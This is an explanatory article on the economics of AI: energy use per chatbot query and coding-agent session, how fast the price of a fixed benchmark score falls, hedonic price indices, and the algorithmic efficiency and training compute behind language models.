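The most thorough estimate for chatbots comes from Microsoft researchers. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, published in *Joule* in August 2026, estimates that the median query to a large, well-run system uses 0.31 watt-hours (about 1,100 joules), and that half of all queries use between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours. It finds that well-known public estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because they assume conditions unlike those in a working data centre. An earlier version, *Energy Use of AI Inference* by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, put the median at 0.34 watt-hours.

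The Stanford measurements show how such overestimates arise. Qwen3-8B used 1.8 watt-hours per query when it ran one query at a time on a B200, almost six times the Microsoft median for much larger models. In a batch of 64, it used 0.15 watt-hours per query.

Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, about twice the Microsoft figure. That estimate includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which most estimates omit.

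Longer answers need much more energy. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* explains that the Microsoft study assumes about 300 output tokens for an ordinary query and 5,000 for one with long reasoning. The longer answer takes 3.91 watt-hours, which is 13 times the energy for about 17 times the tokens.

Agents can use hundreds of times as much energy as a chat reply, but their energy use is much less certain. Anthropic has published no energy figures per prompt or per token, according to The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, so users of its coding agent, Claude Code, have to estimate them. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, used the energy of a typical chat query to estimate the energy of each kind of token, then applied those estimates to the token counts in his own records. He estimated that his median session used about 41 watt-hours.

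Zeke Hausfather, the climate scientist who writes The Climate Brink, estimated the energy used by his own AI work over eight weeks in 2026. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Three methods gave between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours, with a best estimate of 170, or 150 watt-hours per prompt. His median session used about 600 watt-hours, 15 times as much as Couch's, mainly because he gave the agent much larger jobs.

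| Task | Estimated energy |
|---|---|
| Median chatbot query | 0.31 Wh |
| Query with long reasoning | 3.9 Wh |
| Couch's median coding session | 41 Wh |
| Hausfather's average coding prompt | 150 Wh |
| Hausfather's median coding session | 600 Wh |

Energy per token does not make such different tasks comparable. Hausfather's total is about 0.2 joules per token, far below the 3 to 4 joules that measurements of mid-sized models suggest. The difference arises because 96% of his tokens were earlier text that the agent re-read from a stored record, which he assumed takes a tenth of the energy of reading new text. Only 0.4% were newly written. Varying that fraction of the energy from 1% to 25% accounts for much of the uncertainty in his estimate.

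Google reported that the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in one year, far more than a 40% annual improvement in chip efficiency could explain. Better models, better software and fuller use of the machines probably account for most of the difference. But the median prompt is not a fixed task, because the questions people ask and the quality of the answers change from year to year. To measure progress in capability per joule, developers would have to publish the energy that successive models need to reach the same score on the same test.

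## The falling price of a fixed benchmark score

Researchers can already make this comparison with money instead of energy, because companies post prices and testers publish scores. They choose a score on a benchmark and record, at each date, the lowest price at which any model on sale reaches it. This fixed-score price does not depend on the benchmark scale's arbitrary zero and units, which make points per dollar a poor measure.

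### Pricing light instead of electricity

In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus, who also compiled the long series of computing costs, took a similar approach to lighting. People buy candles, lamp oil, bulbs and electricity in order to see, so he measured the price of light itself, per lumen-hour, where lumens measure how much light a lamp gives off. A 100-watt incandescent bulb and a 15-watt LED both give about 1,600 lumens. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour of that light costs 1.5 cents with the incandescent bulb and 0.23 cents with the LED, so the price of light falls by 85% while the price of electricity stays the same. Nordhaus concluded that conventional price indices had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of about a thousand.

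In AI, tokens are the input, like electricity for a lamp, and right answers are the output, like light. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices fell more slowly within market tiers, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. These figures are a poor guide to the price of a right answer, because a newer model gets more questions right and may use far more tokens on each question.

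A March 2025 study by Epoch AI shows how to build a price series for answers at a fixed benchmark score. One target was GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A model enters the series if it scores at least 33% and costs less than every earlier model that did so.

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
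| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year based on only the first and last prices. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all six prices and got 40-fold a year. Neither rate describes any particular year well, since the price fell 46-fold in eleven weeks in early 2024 and only 8% over the next seven months. The target score is also low, given that guessing on this four-choice test scores 25% on average.

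### Matched-model and hedonic indices

A fixed-score series tracks only the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date. Statistical agencies want an index for the whole market, and they have two main ways to allow for changes in quality. A matched-model index compares each product's price with its price a month earlier and averages the changes. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality, then measures how the price of a given quality changes.

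Suppose a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens. A year later it cuts the price to $9.50 and launches a much better model at $10. A matched-model index records only the 5% price cut, because the new model has no earlier price to compare. A hedonic index also counts the extra capability that $10 now buys.

Zhu computed both kinds of index from 21,024 posted prices, using a capability scale fitted to benchmark scores. The hedonic regression is

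log *p* = *α* + *βθ* + *δ*ₜ

where *p* is a model's price per token in month *t*, *θ* is its capability, *β* is how much more buyers pay for each extra unit of capability, and *δ*ₜ is the price level in that month for a model of given capability. Between any two months, the index changes by the change in the average log price of the models on sale, minus *β* times the change in their average capability.

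From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year. The gain in capability was worth 0.58 a year, so the hedonic index fell by 0.51, or about 40% a year. The matched-model indices fell only 7% a year, missing 86% of the decline, because developers seldom cut the prices of existing models and instead release better ones at similar prices. Half of the decline in the hedonic index came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

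No statistical agency appears to publish an official price index for AI services. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without hedonic adjustment to price software in its consumer price index, and its staff have explored hedonic methods for cloud computing. The closest thing to an official index is the OECD's quality-adjusted measure of AI prices, which fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year. There are also private indices, including a weekly one, described in the forum post *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, that covers 1,752 price listings from 44 vendors. It uses the matched-model method, so it probably misses most of the effect of new models.

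A hedonic index covers more of the market than a fixed-score price but depends on more assumptions. Its coefficient *β* is a price per unit of capability, so the index depends on the distances between models on the capability scale, which a fixed-score price does not use.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of how fast fixed-score prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI's 2025 study calculated 21 trends like the one for GPT-4's GPQA score, across six benchmarks, and found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), gives a new estimate of 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter, as does its summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026). *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence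 Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the software company CatalystNeuro, puts the latest year's fall at about 30-fold.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Tokens, from the cheapest model at a set score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A complete benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
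| Roodman and Bye | One benchmark question | 2023 to mid-2026 | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | One task, at a set level of Artificial Analysis' index | Year to August 2026 | about 30-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens, across all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues give part of the explanation. Epoch AI's 2025 study measured the price per token and left out reasoning models, which may have a low price per token but use many tokens. The price of a whole run includes those extra tokens. However, when Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the cost of running the tests, the two mostly agreed. Where they differed most, the price fell 400-fold a year per token and 200-fold a year per run. That gap is too small to explain the difference between a median of 50-fold and 5- to 10-fold.

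Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that their data start later and so miss unusually rapid change in the technology's first years. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's results, in which the fastest trends began after January 2024. When Epoch AI dropped all earlier data, the median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year.

A better explanation is that many of Epoch AI's trends cover short periods and few models. The 900-fold yearly rate is extrapolated from four models released over seven months, during which the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The 9-fold trend, for a test of short programming problems, covers 18 months. Gundlach and colleagues used 53 price points on GPQA Diamond and 42 on a mathematics test.

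The price of a score also falls faster when the score is new. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium, which competition and better technology then remove. In their example from the fast phase, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That 725-fold fall is about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate.

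Extending the initial rate for two years would predict a price drop of about 5,600-fold. If the quarterly rate instead slows steadily from the first figure to the second (on a logarithmic scale), the price falls about 350-fold over two years. An average such as 13-fold a year combines scores of different ages, so it underestimates how fast the newest abilities will get cheaper and overestimates the rate for old ones.

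Zhu's figure is much lower mainly because it describes the average listing, including old models that no careful buyer would choose. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, token prices fell 1.6-fold a year at the level of the median model of January 2025 and 2.3-fold at a higher level. Both rates are still far below 13-fold. Roodman's method lets the buyer choose among reasoning settings as well as models, so a new model that needs little reasoning can cut the cost of an answer without a lower token price. This probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, but nobody has reconciled the two series.

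### Comparisons with other technologies

Roodman and Bye compare AI with other technologies whose prices fell quickly. By their figures, the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as compute, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples appear to be ratios of logarithmic rates, which would mean that DNA sequencing became about 47% cheaper each year, compute 35%, batteries 13% and electricity 5%.

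The comparison with electricity exaggerates AI's lead, because electricity is an input and a benchmark answer is a service. Light would be a closer match, and its price fell faster than electricity's because lamps improved too. The electricity figure also averages a century, whereas AI's covers a few years near the start of its commercial life. Compute is an input to AI, so AI answers should get cheaper faster than compute whenever models improve. DNA sequencing is the fairest of the four comparisons, since customers pay for the finished sequence. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and that their numbers are not exact.

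### Gundlach and colleagues' method and results

Gundlach and colleagues collected old price lists from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis' website and took the lowest price on offer for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens that Epoch AI had recorded for each model on each test, which gave the cost of a complete run. They then fitted

log(cost) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × log-odds(score) + *b*₂ × time

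where *b*₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost for a model with a given score. In their main analysis, they removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who follows the market would not choose it.

| Benchmark | Annual fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
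| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes values below one, which would mean that prices rose, so the data do not establish that the price of a fixed score fell on that benchmark. Only 13 price points remained there after filtering. On all three benchmarks, the estimated rate of decline is lower when the calculation includes the models that the filter removed. Gundlach and colleagues think the developers of those models were aiming for qualities such as speed or for abilities these benchmarks don't test.

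The regression gives one rate for all scores, so they also divided the GPQA Diamond results into score bands and followed the cheapest models within each. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that cheaper designs and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, may have helped strong models more than weak ones. Roodman and Bye's finding about age could also explain the difference, because models reached the top scores most recently. A price series based on simple abilities would fall about as fast as the price of computer chips, while one based on the newest abilities would fall many times faster.

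Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how much of the rise in scores is associated with higher spending by comparing the yearly gain in log-odds with and without an adjustment for the cost of the run. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the gain was 1.30 a year without the adjustment and 0.68 with it. These gains would raise a score of 50% to 79% and 66%, respectively. Each tenfold increase in cost was associated with 0.57 more log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 64%.

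This gap is the basis for the estimate that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending. The estimate comes from the sample of best-value models. The seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond gained 1.00 a year with or without the adjustment. This result limits the finding but does not refute it, because seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of cost.

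Adjusting for cost lowered the yearly gain only from 2.6 to 2.2 on the mathematics test and from 1.1 to 0.89 on the software test. At one point, a $0.10 run on the mathematics test could match the score of a $1.00 run from about three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues think reinforcement learning may have improved these skills without making each answer more expensive.

The frontier price, the cost of running the best model available at a given date, instead rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. These rates are rough because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests.

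### When no price exists

A fixed-score series begins only when a model first reaches the score, so it leaves out the largest change, from impossible to possible.

The first price can also be a poor starting point. On ARC-AGI-1, the price of matching the early version of o3's score appears to have fallen about 6,800-fold, from $4,560 a puzzle to $0.67 with Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort. But people could have been hired in 2024 to solve the puzzles for about $5 each, so for a buyer who only wanted them solved, the price has fallen about sevenfold.

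Including the price of human work this way makes the series start earlier and fall more slowly. It is the right choice for measuring how much money AI saves, and it follows the same logic as letting a human expert answer when calculating cost per success. A forecaster measuring how fast the technology improves would leave human prices out.

### When benchmarks saturate or leak

Once most new models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer separates strong models from weak ones. A fixed score on it still has a price, but that price is for an old ability that has probably entered its slow phase. By Zhu's count, between one and six benchmarks in the data had saturated, depending on how close to the maximum scores must be to count. To follow newer abilities, researchers have to start a new series on a harder test. They can join the two series only by putting both tests on one capability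 scale, which again requires the assumptions of the hedonic method.

If test questions or close copies of them get into training data, a small, cheap model can score higher than its ability warrants. It then sets a record low price for a capability it does not really have, which makes the price series fall too fast. Epoch AI warns that developers sometimes train on benchmark data by accident or use knowledge of a benchmark to guide training. Its 2025 series would be sensitive to this because one small model, Microsoft's Phi 4, set the last and lowest price in nine of the 21 trends. If Phi 4's scores were inflated, all nine would look steeper than they should.

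Zhu tested for leaks by checking whether a benchmark was easier for models released in some years than for equally capable models released in others. Six of the nine testable benchmarks showed this pattern, which is consistent with leaks but could have other causes. The price index fell more slowly without those six. The table shows the annual fall in the price of a token under three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

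| Treatment of errors | All benchmarks | Without the six flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's range of plausible capabilities (main method) | 40% | 29% |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Estimates taken as exact | 59% | 32% |

The index changed because the six flagged benchmarks had made price appear to rise more steeply with capability. With the estimates taken as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.7 times as much with all benchmarks included and 1.6 times as much without the six. The models on sale improved by nearly the same number of standard deviations either way, so each improvement had less effect on the index. Without the flagged benchmarks, the main method's result is also too uncertain to show that prices fell.

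### Margins, subsidies and withdrawn models

Prices can fall because the technology improves or because sellers accept less profit. The venture capital firm a16z argued in 2024 that open models, which competing companies can host, had reduced profit margins and lowered prices. Investors' money may also lower prices. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that AI companies make large losses, and suggested that the curve would be much flatter if one added those losses to the price.

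Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of competition by comparing price declines for all models with those for open-weight models, which anyone can run and which should therefore sell at close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open ones, so competition would account for little of the decline. On the mathematics test, they fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold, so it would account for much more. The researchers then divided the open-weight rates by the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year, and attributed the remaining factor of roughly three a year to better algorithms. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of models. When they included every open model on GPQA Diamond, prices fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced.

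List prices may also differ from what customers pay. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and developers charge less for work that can wait or for text that the model has already processed. Zhu notes that the prices people paid fell faster than the index if discounts grew over the period, and more slowly if discounts shrank. Gundlach and colleagues removed promotional listings with a price of zero, since a free offer would otherwise make the price of its score zero from that day on.

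Some prices rise because cheap hosting companies drop an older model and only expensive ones still offer it. Gundlach and colleagues saw such increases but excluded them because they don't reflect changes in the technology, and a newer model can usually achieve the same score for less. But a business that has tuned its software to the older model still has to pay the higher price or the cost of switching. The benchmark score doesn't measure how well a model works with that software.

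Outside benchmarks, most buyers care about the price of a finished task. Zhu tried to build an index of this price too, by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tasks. The results could not show whether the price had risen or fallen, because Artificial Analysis had measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models in Roodman's series of cheapest options, so they do not contradict the estimate of a 13-fold fall each year. Zhu concludes that an index for finished tasks needs token counts measured every month.

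### Cheaper AI and a dearer frontier

AI is getting cheaper if you track the price of a fixed benchmark score, and more expensive if you track the price of the best model. The next table illustrates this with invented prices, in which the price of any fixed score falls to a tenth each year and a better model appears each year at five times the price of the last.

| Score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
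|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| 75% | unavailable | $500 | $50 |
| 85% | unavailable | unavailable | $2,500 |

Each row shows the price of a fixed score, which falls over time. The first prices in each row form the frontier series, which rises from $100 to $500 to $2,500. Points per dollar increase 100-fold for a buyer content with 60% but decrease 18-fold for one who always buys the best model. A single figure for the growth of intelligence per dollar cannot describe both buyers.

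Multiplying the two rates gives the ratio between the cost of the newest model and the current cost of matching last year's best score. In the table, the ratio is 10 × 5 = 50, so in year 3 a score of 85% costs $2,500 and 75% costs $50. The ranges from Gundlach and colleagues, a 5- to 10-fold fall and a 3- to 18-fold rise, imply a ratio between 15 and 180. The frontier price rises when the computation needed for a new record grows by a larger factor than the price of computation falls. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the record becomes ten times more expensive.

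Someone with a fixed budget still gains every year. In the table, $100 buys a score of 60% in the first year and 75% in the third, with $50 left over. The frontier price matters to buyers who need an ability that only the newest model has or must outdo a rival with access to the same models. Gundlach and colleagues worry that if this price keeps rising, access to the best models, which many consumers have today, may narrow to people and organisations with large budgets.

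Total spending can also grow while every fixed score gets cheaper to reach. CatalystNeuro expects this and compares it to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If the cost of having a model read a contract falls from ten cents to one cent, a law firm might have it read 20 times as many contracts, which would double the firm's bill.

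## The compute needed to match an earlier model

Price series track what customers pay to run finished models. Researchers measure how quickly the methods for building models improve by fixing a result and tracking the training compute needed to reach it. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce that compute. Because it is a ratio of two amounts of compute, it doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero point, as points per dollar does.

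### From image recognition to language models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published an influential early series of estimates of the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less training compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, chips that double in performance every two years would improve about 11-fold, so better methods had contributed more than better hardware.

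*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) contrasts this with the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5's score on a general-knowledge test, which fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. The two numbers are not comparable, because the first measures the operations needed to train an image classifier and the second measures what customers pay for answers.

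Epoch AI extended the method to language models in 2024, holding prediction loss fixed. From hundreds of models published between 2012 and 2023, its researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 2.8-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold in all. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment written for governments, rounded the rate to threefold a year and projected a 27-fold improvement by the end of 2026.

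The estimate may be too high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Parker Whitfill's objection that compute and measured efficiency are correlated across models, which makes their effects hard to separate. Correcting for this might cut the total by a factor of about ten, leaving a little over twofold a year.

### A sixfold fall each year

The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues holds capability fixed instead of loss, using the scale that later became the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that

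capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). The researchers used the slope of 0.168 from the LLaMA models as *k* and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among models that set capability records. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

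By these numbers, better methods account for roughly 0.30 of the 0.55 units by which record capability rose each year. The remaining 0.25 units would require compute to grow 4.5-fold a year, close to the 4.1-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on *k*, as the paper's results for each LLaMA generation show:

| Source of *k* | *k* | Annual fall in compute, most capable models | Annual fall in compute, most efficient models |
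|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 8-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 30-fold |

A lower *k* means that extra compute helps less, so more of the progress must come from better methods. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range for the most capable models is 1- to 50-fold a year. For the models with the highest *b* at each date, their central estimate is ninefold a year.

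### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Progress in AI methods can be measured by how much less compute a developer now needs to match an old model, or by how much further better methods let the best developers go. The first can be observed directly, by comparing the training compute of the old model with that of newer models that match it. The second requires estimating what would have happened if someone had trained a very large model with old methods, because nobody did.

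Catching up can be much faster, because a developer can distil a small model from a stronger one and knows from the start that the target is reachable. An informal analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 used Epoch AI's compute estimates to track the least training compute with which any model had reached each score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. That compute fell 16-fold a year at the median score level, and 57-fold a year when the analyst weighted the levels by how reliable they seemed.

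Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year. But it costs more to run because it reasons at length before answering, which uses many more tokens. Some of the saving in training compute is therefore a shift to inference compute.

The rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest comes from a seven-month series that began with xAI's Grok 3, which critics think relied on enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. A week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, a larger drop than a week of improvement in methods could explain. When the analyst removed Grok 3 and another model that critics questioned, the weighted rate fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

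Newer models may also score well because their developers trained for these benchmarks. Ho and colleagues did a similar calculation and got a median fall of about tenfold a year, with a range from 2- to 400-fold, but they considered the result unreliable. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold. A critic of the method still forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year, so there is reasonable agreement that the compute needed to catch up is falling faster than the old threefold figure suggests.

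### Why one efficiency number may not exist

All these rates treat a better method as something that divides the compute requirement by a fixed factor. Scaling laws show when this is true. Suppose an old method has a loss of *A*₁ · *C*^(−α₁) and a new one has a loss of *A*₂ · *C*^(−α₂), where *C* is training compute and the loss excludes the part that no model can remove. To reach a target loss *L*, the old method needs (*A*₁/*L*)^(1/α₁) operations and the new one needs (*A*₂/*L*)^(1/α₂). The new method therefore reduces compute by a factor of

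(*A*₁/*L*)^(1/α₁) / (*A*₂/*L*)^(1/α₂)

If the exponents are equal, *L* cancels and the saving is (*A*₁/*A*₂)^(1/α) at every target loss. If they differ, the saving is proportional to *L*^(1/α₂ − 1/α₁). When the new method has the larger exponent, this power is negative, so the saving grows as the target falls.

Gundlach and colleagues measured such a difference between two designs of neural network. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time, was a leading design for language before 2017. The Transformer, introduced that year, is the basis of today's language models. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted *A* = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and *A* = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for a modern Transformer. Putting these values into the formula gives:

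| Target loss above the floor | LSTM compute | Transformer compute | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8-fold |
| 2.5 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 25-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 210-fold |
| 1.0 | 7.3 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 1,100-fold |

The paper gives 7.9-fold and 29-fold for the top two rows. These figures probably differ from the table's because the paper's published coefficients are rounded. The bottom two rows extend the curves far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. The saving varies more than 100-fold across the four rows, even though they all compare the same two designs.

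The fitted curves cross near 10¹³ operations when extrapolated to smaller training runs, so a researcher comparing the designs at that size would have seen no advantage in the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers may overlook methods whose benefits appear only in large training runs.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues then tried to account for Epoch AI's 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern features from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most features cut the compute needed by less than half. All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, less than the factor of 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual savings.

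They next extended their scaling curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical for notable models in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold. The better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found cuts it another 3.7-fold, and improvements that help equally at every scale cut it 2.6-fold. Together these reduce the compute needed about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose savings depend on the amount of compute, account for 88% of the total.

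At 10¹⁶ operations, the total saving over the same period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware from doubling every two years for a decade.

The result rests on extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gave totals from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The share that depends on scale varied much less than the total. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better.

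Measured efficiency growth depends as much on the choice of baseline as on the size of the training run. Suppose a developer trains a series of Transformers with exponentially growing compute, all using a mixture-of-experts design that roughly halves the compute needed to reach a given performance. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at about twice that of ordinary Transformers.

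*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses two very different estimates of how fast methods improve. One counts only the 2.6-fold gain that is independent of scale, which works out to about 9% a year from 2012 to 2023. The other is a roughly threefold annual gain inferred from the falling prices of open models.

The forum post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that recent open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 achieved much larger savings in compute, but concedes that some came from distillation or labelled data. A reply on behalf of the researchers points out that their study ends in early 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and several newer techniques. The study is therefore weak evidence about how far progress since then has depended on scale.

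Forecasters who study whether AI could speed up its own development need to know how fast methods would improve if the supply of chips stayed fixed. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show why the usual calculation is biased for this purpose. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods appear to need 3.3 times less compute. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the improvement at constant compute would be 2.5-fold.

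Davidson guesses that the bias is small in practice, because companies probably compare methods every few months, before their training runs have grown much. Only the companies have the data to check this, and he asks them to publish it.

### What outsiders know about training compute

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the training compute behind Anthropic's models were typically too high. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this count includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

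In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from outside, revised his guess for the Claude Opus 4 series. He had assumed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips. He now thinks Anthropic probably used 16-bit arithmetic and the equivalent of about 25,000 chips. An H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones, so the two changes cut his estimate by three quarters, to about 7.5 × 10²⁵. He also had to lower his assumptions about the size of the model, the amount of training text and how fully Anthropic uses its chips when serving customers.

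Kaplan's statement covers most models, but Nesov suspects that the largest, such as Claude Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic had made a similar correction earlier, when it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

On a chart of capability against compute, an overestimate puts a model too far to the right. If every estimate were four times too high, the slope would stay the same and efficiency gains, which are ratios, would be unaffected. Uneven errors do distort the results. Suppose two equally capable models came out a year apart and the newer one actually used 24 times less compute. Outsiders would measure a sixfold gain if they overestimated only the newer model's compute fourfold, and a 96-fold gain if they overestimated only the older model's compute by the same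 factor.

Charts that compare developers have the same problem. If outsiders overestimate a company's compute, the company looks inefficient next to one that publishes its figures, and capability seems to rise more slowly with compute than it does. Closed models with no compute estimate are left out, which can make catching up look faster or slower depending on which models are missing.

Another weakness of catch-up series is that they follow the model with the least compute at each level, so an underestimate can set a record, while an overestimate is usually left out. Early versions of the informal analysis gave rates of around 200-fold a year, before the analyst corrected a few faulty entries.

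Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, also reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. If so, recent methods improve capability a great deal without larger runs, unlike most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Compute would also be a less reliable proxy for capability in law. According to the news report, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models, and Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026.

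### Costs the series leave out

A series that holds prediction loss fixed misses the benefits of reinforcement learning. Figures in the same Chinese report show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses, 0.904 and 0.902, so such a series would show almost no improvement in methods between them. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, less than o3.

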